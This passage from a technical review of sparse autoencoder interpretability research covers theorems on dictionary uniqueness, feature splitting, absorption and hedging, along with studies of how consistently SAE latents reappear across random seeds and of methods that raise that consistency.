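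The proof begins with a dictionary made of the $m$ most prevalent atoms. Its average squared error is at most $K\,T(m)$, so a well-trained dictionary also has a small error when the tail is small. The trained dictionary must therefore reconstruct nearly everything that most sets of $K$ co-occurring atoms can produce. It might do so by using different latents in each small region. To rule this out, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg show that similar activations must have similar latent values. They then find a region where the same $K$ latents stay active, and these latents span almost the same subspace as the $K$ atoms. Across many sets that include "tree", only one atom and one latent are common to all. If two atoms always occurred together, this last step would fail and only the subspace they span together could be recovered, which matters for continuous concepts.

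The guarantee is weak. If prevalence falls as rank to the power $-a$, with $a$ above 1, the theorem covers on the order of $m^{1-1/a}$ atoms, where $m$ is the width. For $a$ = 2 that is the square root of the width, or about 128 atoms for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, up to a constant, so doubling the number of guaranteed atoms requires four times the width. For $a$ = 1.5 the number drops to about 25, and for $a$ of 1 or less the theorem does not guarantee a set of atoms that grows with the width.

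The constant $C$ is a bigger problem, because following the published proof with $K$ = 8 gives a value above $10^{190}$. For $a$ = 2 the number of guaranteed atoms is roughly $\sqrt{m/C}$, so the guarantee covers no atoms in any undersized dictionary that anyone could train. The theorem still implies that prevalent atoms enter a dictionary early and remain as it grows.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge that their bound is loose, and their simulations suggest that SAEs do much better than the bound. They generated data from 4,096 known atoms, with eight active at a time and some atoms appearing more often than others. At the correct sparsity level, 94 to 96% of the latents in each smaller SAE had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger one. Setting the sparsity level far too low reduced this share considerably.

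Regular data exclude hierarchies, because a child feature such as "labrador" never occurs without its parent "dog". A separate theorem covers families of one parent and two children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary has a latent that matches the activity of each of the three. The children's directions, however, are not unique. If the parent has value $z_p$ and direction $a_p$, and the child has $z_c$ and $a_c$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

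$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

Both dictionaries have the same latents active on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs. For perpendicular directions and $\lambda$ = 1, the cosine between the two versions of the child is 0.71. Two equally good dictionaries could therefore narrowly pass or fail a test of decoder cosine, even though every latent is active on the same inputs in both.

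### Atoms and molecules

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also sketch an informal model of splitting, in which the latents of a small dictionary are "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. Their example has perpendicular atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every input is either pet + cat or pet + dog. The best directions depend on how many latents the dictionary can spare for this family:

| Latents | Directions | Active on each input | Squared error |
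|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | 2 | 0 |

With one latent, the dictionary appears to contain the parent, because the latent is active on all pets. With two, neither latent is active on all pets, and an observer would report that "pet" had split. With three, the dictionary contains the parent again. On this view, the splitting that researchers see as dictionaries grow is a middle stage. Experiments that vary dictionary width can test this prediction.

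In this example, three latents reconstruct the inputs no better than two, and more of them are active, so the loss doesn't favour adding the third. The third becomes useful if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, because a single latent covers only one ratio between them. The prediction therefore requires this variation, as well as a sparsity level that allows two latents to be active at once.

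To look for molecules in practice, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used the directions of a dictionary with 131,072 latents as stand-ins for atoms. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 was active on the word "transform", the *Transformers* films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. They closely reconstructed its direction from 17 directions in the large dictionary, and several of the main ones matched these separate meanings. This is good evidence that a larger dictionary can separate what a smaller one mixes, but it doesn't show that the pieces are atoms, because they assumed that the largest dictionary's latents were atoms.

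The model could explain why Templeton and colleagues found latents about Alcatraz and the Presidio near their Golden Gate Bridge latent. All three latents may contain the same atom for San Francisco, which would make their directions similar. If so, the team's dictionaries were trained to be too sparse, and an SAE with more active latents could represent the city and each landmark separately.

### The savings from composition and absorption

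Mixing features can reduce the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction. Suppose an input is $w_1 + w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct the input exactly when each takes the value 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent whose direction is the unit vector along the sum also reconstructs it exactly, but with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about 1.41.

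This saving favours composition. In the example of three colours and three shapes, the nine combined latents have an L1 norm of 1.41 per input, compared with 2 for the six separate ones. In a TopK SAE with $k$ = 1, the six separate latents can represent only the colour or the shape, which gives a squared error of 1, while the nine combined latents give no error. With $k$ = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly and the incentive disappears. The number of latents needed for composition grows quickly. Three properties with ten values each need 30 separate latents or 1,000 combined ones.

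The nine combined latents reproduce the data exactly with fewer active latents than the six atoms do. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which requires rich data. These data are not rich because red never occurs with blue, and colour and shape always have the same relative strength. If the strengths varied independently, inputs showing a blue square would fill part of a plane, and one "blue square" latent could reproduce only a line within it.

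*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) considers composition when the number of latents is unlimited. Whenever two latents are active on an input, a new latent pointing directly at that input would lower the L1 penalty. One optimal dictionary therefore has a separate latent for every data point. Fewer suffice when several points lie in the same direction from the decoder bias, or when points are so close to the bias that encoding them would raise the penalty more than it would reduce reconstruction error. Under an L1 penalty, splitting can thus continue past the model's features until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent.

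Absorption needs fewer latents, because it reuses one that already exists. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that it pays whenever one feature implies another. Let $f_1$ be the direction for words beginning with S and $f_2$ the direction for the word "short". The general latent reads the activation along $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the specific latent writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. On "short", the general latent's value is $1-\delta$ and the specific latent supplies the missing $\delta$, so the reconstruction is perfect throughout. The expected L1 cost is

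$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ that of any other word beginning with S. If these are 1% and 9%, full absorption lowers the cost from 0.11 to 0.10.

This calculation overstates how much the sparsity penalty falls for SAEs that fix every decoder direction at length 1, because $f_2 + \delta f_1$ is longer than that. With the length fixed, the penalty on "short" is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, this falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1, so the conclusion still holds. The argument does depend on the hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Otherwise, a latent carrying both directions would add the general feature's direction to the reconstruction when that feature was absent.

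### Which latents can coexist under an L1 penalty

Dorrell derives a more general condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming that the data come from sparse features. Take two latents J and K whose decoder directions have cosine $c$, and suppose K is off on some inputs. Measure K's value relative to its average, as $u_K = (f_K - \bar f_K)/\bar f_K$, so that $u_K$ is −1 when K is off. The dictionary can be optimal only if

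$$\min_{f_J=0} u_K \;\le\; -c \;\le\; \max_{f_J=0} u_K$$

where the minimum and maximum cover the inputs on which J is off. In words, K has to vary enough while J is off. Independent sparse features pass easily, because each takes its full range of values in the other's absence.

Hierarchies fail because the narrower latent is off whenever the broader one is. If J stands for dogs and K for labradors, $u_K$ is always −1 when J is off, so $c$ would have to equal 1, meaning that the two latents would need the same direction. Splitting avoids this problem by giving each breed its own latent, so that no latent's activity implies another's. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents are stable at any angle if each is off at least half the time. Absorption also avoids the problem, because it turns "dog" into "dog, but not labrador".

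Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Among roughly 14 million pairs of latents, none violated it on text like the training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, where some latents were active only when another was. Whether two latents look like parent and child therefore depends partly on the text. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it applies to an ideal dictionary, in which latents take the best possible values for each input without being limited by an encoder.

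Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predict that parent and child latents coexist in large dictionaries. This appears to conflict with the result above, but both can be correct because they concern different objectives. Under a fixed sparsity level, a second active latent incurs no penalty as long as the limit allows it, whereas an L1 penalty applies whenever it is active. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also let the child be more strongly active than the parent. Full absorption would then require a negative value for the parent latent, which an SAE cannot produce. Together, the results suggest that a missing parent latent may reflect the sparsity penalty and provide little evidence about the model.

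### When one direction replaces a family

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that the dictionary keeps the parent direction and loses the children. Each family has a shared direction $v$ and children $v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ measures how distinctive each child is. Several children can be active at once, as when a text mentions apples, bananas and pears.

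Suppose $k$ children are active and the loss charges $\lambda$ for each active latent. Separate child latents reconstruct the input perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. The more children are active together, the weaker the penalty needed to replace them with the parent. Under this comparison, the parent never replaces a child that always appears alone.

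On synthetic data with a varying number of active children, the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 settings. That check computed the same two quantities the formula is derived from, so it mainly confirms that a typical $k$ can replace the whole distribution. Trained TopK SAEs are a more demanding test, and they came within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries contained a parent latent alongside latents for the children's distinctive parts.

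The formula compares only two strategies, and a wide dictionary could do better than both by using one latent for each combination of children. For four children, that takes 15 latents, with only one active at a time and no error. The threshold is therefore most relevant to dictionaries too narrow to have a latent for each combination.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect in Pythia-160M, with a preregistered test based on how often a single latent dominated a family of related words. The correlation was +0.41, contrary to their prediction of −0.6 or lower, and family size explained much of it. They then developed a measure of whether the decoder directions were closer to a family's shared direction or to those of its members, and fixed it before testing new families. It correlated with the predicted threshold at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, in the direction they expected.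 The held-out test makes this more credible than an ordinary second attempt. But the threshold and the measure both depend on the geometry of the same word families, which could produce some of the correlation.

### Too few latents, or too few active

Pressure towards sparsity causes composition and absorption, whereas hedging comes from minimising reconstruction error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features even without a sparsity penalty.

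In one of their examples, a single latent has to represent a parent feature and its child. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. A latent pointing exactly along the parent does not reconstruct the child, so the expected squared error is 0.100. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the child makes the reconstruction of the parent slightly worse but lowers the expected error to 0.070. If the two features occur together on 30% of inputs and the parent alone on 10%, the best tilt is 40 degrees, almost halfway between them. In both cases, a latent pointing exactly along the parent has a higher loss than one that mixes the two features.

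Even without a strict hierarchy, the latent for one feature includes some of another if the two tend to occur together. A strong L1 penalty can prevent this if the correlation is weak, because the mixed latent is active more often. When two features tend to avoid each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, and the penalty does not prevent this.

To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued the training. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly represented features, they should lose those parts. They did, especially in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and the effect persisted at 65,536. In another SAE, a single added latent responded to style sheet links in web pages, and the existing latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

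Narrow dictionaries therefore hedge more, and wide ones absorb more. Matryoshka SAEs have both problems. Their small inner dictionaries must reconstruct the input on their own, which discourages absorption but encourages hedging. In a toy example, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the usual weight in the loss made the two errors nearly cancel. Chanin and colleagues found other cases in which no single weight worked for every latent.

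A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active per input. An SAE with the same average number of active latents (an L0 of 11) recovered all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Researchers who choose the SAE with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity would thus reject the correct dictionary.

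They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. In a smaller example with an average of two active features, they started an SAE at the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, and it still drifted into mixtures. Raising a low L0 to the correct value late in training did not fully remove the mixtures, but starting with L0 too high and then lowering it worked. When L0 stayed too high, mixtures also formed, but many latents remained correct.

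Nobody knows the correct L0 for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between latents in the same dictionary, since latents that contain parts of the same features have similar directions. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best near that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may mix features. The measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one, because the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 for one layer of Gemma.

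### What the theorems leave to experiment

The recovery principle applies to any dictionary with a low enough loss, whatever its seed. Two well-trained dictionaries should therefore agree on the most prevalent atoms but may differ on rare ones. This fits the higher agreement Song and colleagues found for frequently active latents. But the proven bound is too loose to predict the prevalence below which agreement should end. Nobody knows whether SAE training comes close enough to the best possible loss for the theorem to apply either, so researchers can only find out how many latents recur by retraining.

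Latents that agree across seeds could still be mixtures of features, because hedging and absorption depend on how features co-occur in the data and on the design of the loss, and neither changes with the seed. Retraining with a wider dictionary or new text can expose these mixtures, since a wider dictionary should reduce hedging and new text should alter mixtures that depend on correlations in the old text. A parent latent that disappears at one width also needs testing at larger widths and higher sparsity levels, because the theories conflict on whether it should return.

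Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that the activations are sparse sums of atoms, and their theorems cannot confirm this for any particular model. A unique dictionary of the activations also does not show that later layers use its directions. Testing that requires interventions on the model.

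## Retraining with a different random seed

If two runs that differ only in their seed disagree, the training problem has more than one good solution. Early evidence suggested that the seed rarely mattered. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the small language model GPT-2 and found similar latents under different seeds. They saw much less agreement when they trained SAEs only to preserve the model's output, since many sets of latents can produce the same output through different computations in the later layers. Agreement returned when they also penalised errors in those layers' activations.

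### From two runs to nine

In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, reported much less reassuring results. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose called a latent shared if Hungarian matching paired it with the same latent in the other SAE for both encoder and decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

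Most of the other latents were assigned a partner that was largely unrelated to them, so the cosines had two peaks, one for these "orphans" and one for latents with a close counterpart. Many orphans were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where the latent was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a cosine of 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average, but a single SAE will miss some interpretable latents that would appear with another seed.

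Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, that figure would be about 1%. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, which a single overlap figure doesn't show. The share without a counterpart fell slowly as runs were added, and the curve that best fit this decline assumed that some latents would never be matched.

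Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement between seeds, although different seeds could let different specific latents take over cases from a general one. Absorption tends to get worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, whereas both changes increased agreement between seeds. They attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the loss, and conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations but should not be taken as the model's own list of features.

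On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. This helps reconcile the low overlap with the earlier results of Braun and colleagues.

### The chance that a latent returns

Since latents differ so much, it makes sense to measure each one separately. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, published by Gerasimov and colleagues in June 2026, does this with 96 TopK SAEs. They trained each on a billion tokens of GPT-2's activations at layer 7, with 16,384 latents and $k$ = 64. They took one run as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other $N$ = 95. If latent $j$ has decoder direction $d_j$ and run $r$ has directions $d_k^{(r)}$, the estimated reappearance probability is

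$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_k \cos\!\big(d_j, d_k^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the run contains a close enough direction and 0 if it does not. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 runs scores 0.8. The rule is nearest matching on decoder directions alone, but one-to-one matching picked out almost the same set of latents.

The average was about 0.75, so one would expect a single further run to contain about 75% of the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (here, a match in at least 91 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in at most four). About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. They describe the distribution as two groups with relatively few latents between them, though 38% of latents fall between the two cut-offs. For the average to be 0.75, those latents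 must return in roughly 60% of runs on average. A latent picked from a single dictionary is therefore quite likely to be one that appears with some other seeds but not with others.

They repeated the experiment with other types of SAE. HierarchicalTopK, which the table includes, trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels at once. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

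| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
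| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. With about 62 active latents, they left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK with 64. They needed 91 active latents to come close to the reconstruction of a TopK SAE with 32. The trade-off was smaller for JumpReLU, which with 93 active latents reconstructed as well as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

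Song and colleagues ranked TopK first and ReLU last on Pythia-160M, which is hard to reconcile with this table. They argue that TopK should be the most reproducible type because it enforces exact sparsity, one of the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, but those theorems also require perfect reconstruction, which none of these dictionaries achieves. The choice of measure can't explain the conflict either. If 81% of latents have a cosine of at least 0.7 in 95% of runs, the average best cosine must be at least 0.54, above the 0.47 that Song and colleagues measured for ReLU. The two teams studied different models and tuned their SAEs differently, so the ranking of SAE types probably depends on the model and the tuning.

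Among the TopK rows, stability falls steadily as more latents are active. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents leaves fewer ways to solve the training problem. Higher stability does not make the low settings better, though. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed, an SAE with too few active latents learns mixtures of features, and a new seed doesn't change that. The higher agreement at $k$ = 32 could therefore come partly from mixtures that all runs share, and choosing $k$ by stability alone would favour these mixtures.

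As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents first fell and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, because a second table in the same paper lists 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for what appears to be the main setting. The plateau is still evidence against the idea that unstable latents are simply undertrained.

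### What stable and unstable latents respond to

Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tend to respond to spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from the texts that activate it. Among the better descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to words beginning with "Tro" or words containing "wr". Typical stable ones responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, to reflexive pronouns, or to "no longer" and related negations.

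The contrast was clear enough that another language model, GPT-5, sorted 88 of 100 latents into the correct group from their descriptions alone, without being told what the groups were. The word counts show exceptions in both directions.

How often a latent is active is also only a rough guide to whether it will recur. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active latents recurred in all nine of their runs and the least active appeared in only one, but many orphans (latents found in a single run) were active more often than some latents found in all nine. The unstable latents of one run span much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they are not random, although removing them has little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions.

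### Predicting stability from a single run

Few people can afford 96 training runs, or even three. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether one run contains enough information to tell which of its latents would return. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and as unstable if it had one in neither, with the usual decoder cosine of 0.7. They then fitted a simple classifier to six statistics of each latent:

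- how often it is active
- how strong it is when active
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias
- its crowding, meaning the average cosine between its decoder direction and the ten nearest directions in the same dictionary

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it had an 86.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing would give 0.5, and frequency alone gave 0.610. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that matched in only one of the two other runs and latents active too rarely to measure, which makes the task easier than classifying every latent in the dictionary.

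Crowding was the best single predictor of stability, at 0.816, and crowded latents were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be more stable, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction but could divide up a crowded region in many ways. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions correspond to important concepts, which every run uses many latents to represent, while isolated latents arise by chance from the starting weights.

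Another possible explanation is that crowded latents find matches too easily. If a region is full of directions in every run, one of them will fall within the matching threshold even if it represents something else. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the paired latents were active. The median correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match, and the correlation with the match was highest in the most crowded regions. They also randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which preserves its crowded regions but destroys any correspondence between the runs. Crowding then no longer predicted which latents found a match. Given these checks, it is fairly safe to say that the crowded latents recur across runs.

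The latents that return most reliably may still not be good units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat similarity between latents within a dictionary as a warning sign of mixed features, and crowding is close to the same thing. Many of the latents that return could therefore share a mixed-in component that the same training pressure produces in every run. Correlated activity can't rule this out, because a mixture that recurs will also be active on the same tokens each time.

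The classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models without retraining. On Pythia-160M it scored 0.846, compared with 0.852 for a classifier fitted to that model's own labels. On Pythia-410M the scores were 0.819 and 0.831. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to suit the new model. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing, mainly because the effect on reconstruction error varied 142 times as much in GPT-2. Classifiers also transferred poorly across training lengths. One fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on the same model's dictionary after a billion. Such a classifier could help researchers decide which latents to check first, but it doesn't replace a second run for a latent that a safety claim depends on.

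### Why the headline figures differ

Published figures for the share of latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different seed range from under 2% to over 80%. The lowest comes from *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, in which Jedryszek and Crook used ordinary TopK SAEs as a baseline for their own method. All the figures below are for TopK SAEs and a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

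| Study | Model and width | What counts as recurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder matches in one other run, on average | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder matches in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
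| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Encoder and decoder match, three seeds compared | under 2% |

The two rows for GPT-2 describe the same dictionaries, so the gap between 75% and 52% comes entirely from their different definitions. The number of runs also affects whether a latent counts as stable. A latent that returns in 80% of runs has a 64% chance of passing Lim and colleagues' test, which requires two matches, but almost no chance of counting as stable over 95 runs.

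Requiring the encoder to match as well lowers the figure further. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of a stricter rule can be. It compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder picked the same counterpart for 67% of latents, but only 2% also had both cosines above 0.7. At 50 million tokens the figures were 83% and 29%. The paper tested the amount of training data, not the seed. In two of its three printed example pairs, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights.

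Training length probably explains more of the gap between the two Pythia-70M rows than the rule does. Both teams used layer 3, yet fewer than 10% of latents in Jedryszek and Crook's baseline had any decoder match. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, 15% of the labelled latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Their result also depended heavily on $k$. The stable share of the whole dictionary was 64% at $k$ = 64, 56% at $k$ = 128 and 3.4% at $k$ = 256. At $k$ = 256, 69% of latents had died, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. Activations in this model have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and there may be very many ways to combine that many directions into a good reconstruction.

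Dictionary width has a less regular effect. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in wider dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share barely changed at layer 7 of GPT-2. In Pythia-160M, it rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 and fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7. Stability also varied with depth. In GPT-2, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10.

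Some of the variation has no known cause. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported a shared fraction of 53% in an earlier account of the Pythia-160M experiment, compared with 42% in the paper. The earlier account did not require the encoder and decoder to give the same counterpart for a latent, but that can't explain the difference, because the 0.7 threshold already excludes more than 99% of the latents for which they give different ones.

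Most of these figures are also more favourable than fully independent reruns would produce. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all fed the data to every run in the same order, which Lim and colleagues note probably makes latents easier to match. Shared starting weights would make matching easier still. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that its widely used Gemma Scope SAEs all started from one seed, so agreement among those dictionaries is weak evidence that other seeds would find the same latents.

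### Methods that raise agreement

Several groups have changed the training procedure to make runs agree. Such a change can work by helping each run find structure that the model has, or by restricting what any run can learn, in which case the runs would agree whatever the model contained. The clearest example of the second is mutual feature regularization, which trains two SAEs side by side and rewards them for having similar latents. Song and colleagues object that it treats the disagreement between runs without addressing its cause. Because the two SAEs were trained to agree, their agreement is not evidence that their latents reflect structure in the model.

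Archetypal SAEs are a harder case. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, developed them for vision models. They first summarise the activations by 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a fixed matrix $C$, and then build the dictionary as

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $W$ contains nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. The term $\Lambda$ lets each direction differ slightly from its average. With only two centres, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no such difference, every direction would lie on the line segment between them, whatever the seed.

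On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while explained variance hardly changed, from 89.5% to 89.3%. Part of that agreement seems to be built into the method. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so all runs that use the same centres start with the same dictionary, whatever the seed. The latents within each dictionary are also more alike. The reported stable rank implies that a single direction accounts for about 17% of the squared length of the whole dictionary, compared with less than 1% for TopK. A shared component like that raises the cosine even between unrelated latents.

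Fel and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on agreement between runs. They made collages of four objects, ran them through vision models and checked whether a single latent could detect each object. Accuracy was about 95% for archetypal SAEs and about 82% for TopK SAEs. The archetypal latents also lay closer to the directions that the models' final layers use to classify images. So the constraint seems to help SAEs find real structure in images, even if 0.93 overstates how much. The benefit may not carry over to language, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

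Weight regularization is much simpler. Jedryszek and Crook add a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Since they hold decoder directions at length 1, the penalty in effect acts on the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But roughly 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 alive at $k$ = 40. The number of shared latents therefore grew far less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

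Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they have not trained one to check. If they are right, the method discards latents that were unlikely to recur, along with any rare concepts those latents had picked up, without revealing or creating new structure.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, try to give every latent a fixed position. They train an ordered SAE to reconstruct the activation from the first latent alone, from the first two, and so on, averaging the error over all these cases. Matryoshka SAEs do the same with a few larger groups of latents. Wang and colleagues prove that if the data have a unique sparse dictionary, the best ordered SAE recovers it with the most frequent features first.

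The proof assumes uniqueness and establishes only the order. Order did not affect the experiments above, because Hungarian matching ignores it, so any improvement in matched cosine has to come from how the ordered loss guides training. Matched cosine did improve on synthetic data with 100 known features. The ordered SAE's average cosine with the true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE, and the average between runs was 0.66 compared with 0.57. The ordered SAE also had less than a third of the reconstruction error, which surprised Wang and colleagues, since a constraint should not improve the fit. The ordinary SAE may just have trained badly. In a second set of synthetic tests, agreement was similar for both.

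Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, using 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Across the whole dictionary, the ordered SAEs agreed less between seeds than the Matryoshka SAEs did. They agreed more on the earliest latents, up to a cutoff somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048. Ordering thus seems to concentrate agreement in the earliest latents. That could be useful to someone who needs a short list of dependable latents, but the loss also applies the most pressure to those latents.

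Pooling combines latents from separate runs without changing how each run is trained. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of several ordinary TopK SAEs, removed near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across runs. They used the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often as the starting dictionary for a new SAE, which they then fine-tuned on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the latents that reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialised one given the same short training. On standard benchmarks, the pooled SAE was slightly better at representing a given concept with one latent, and its latents had better descriptions. It was slightly worse in two tests that remove latents to change a classifier's behaviour.

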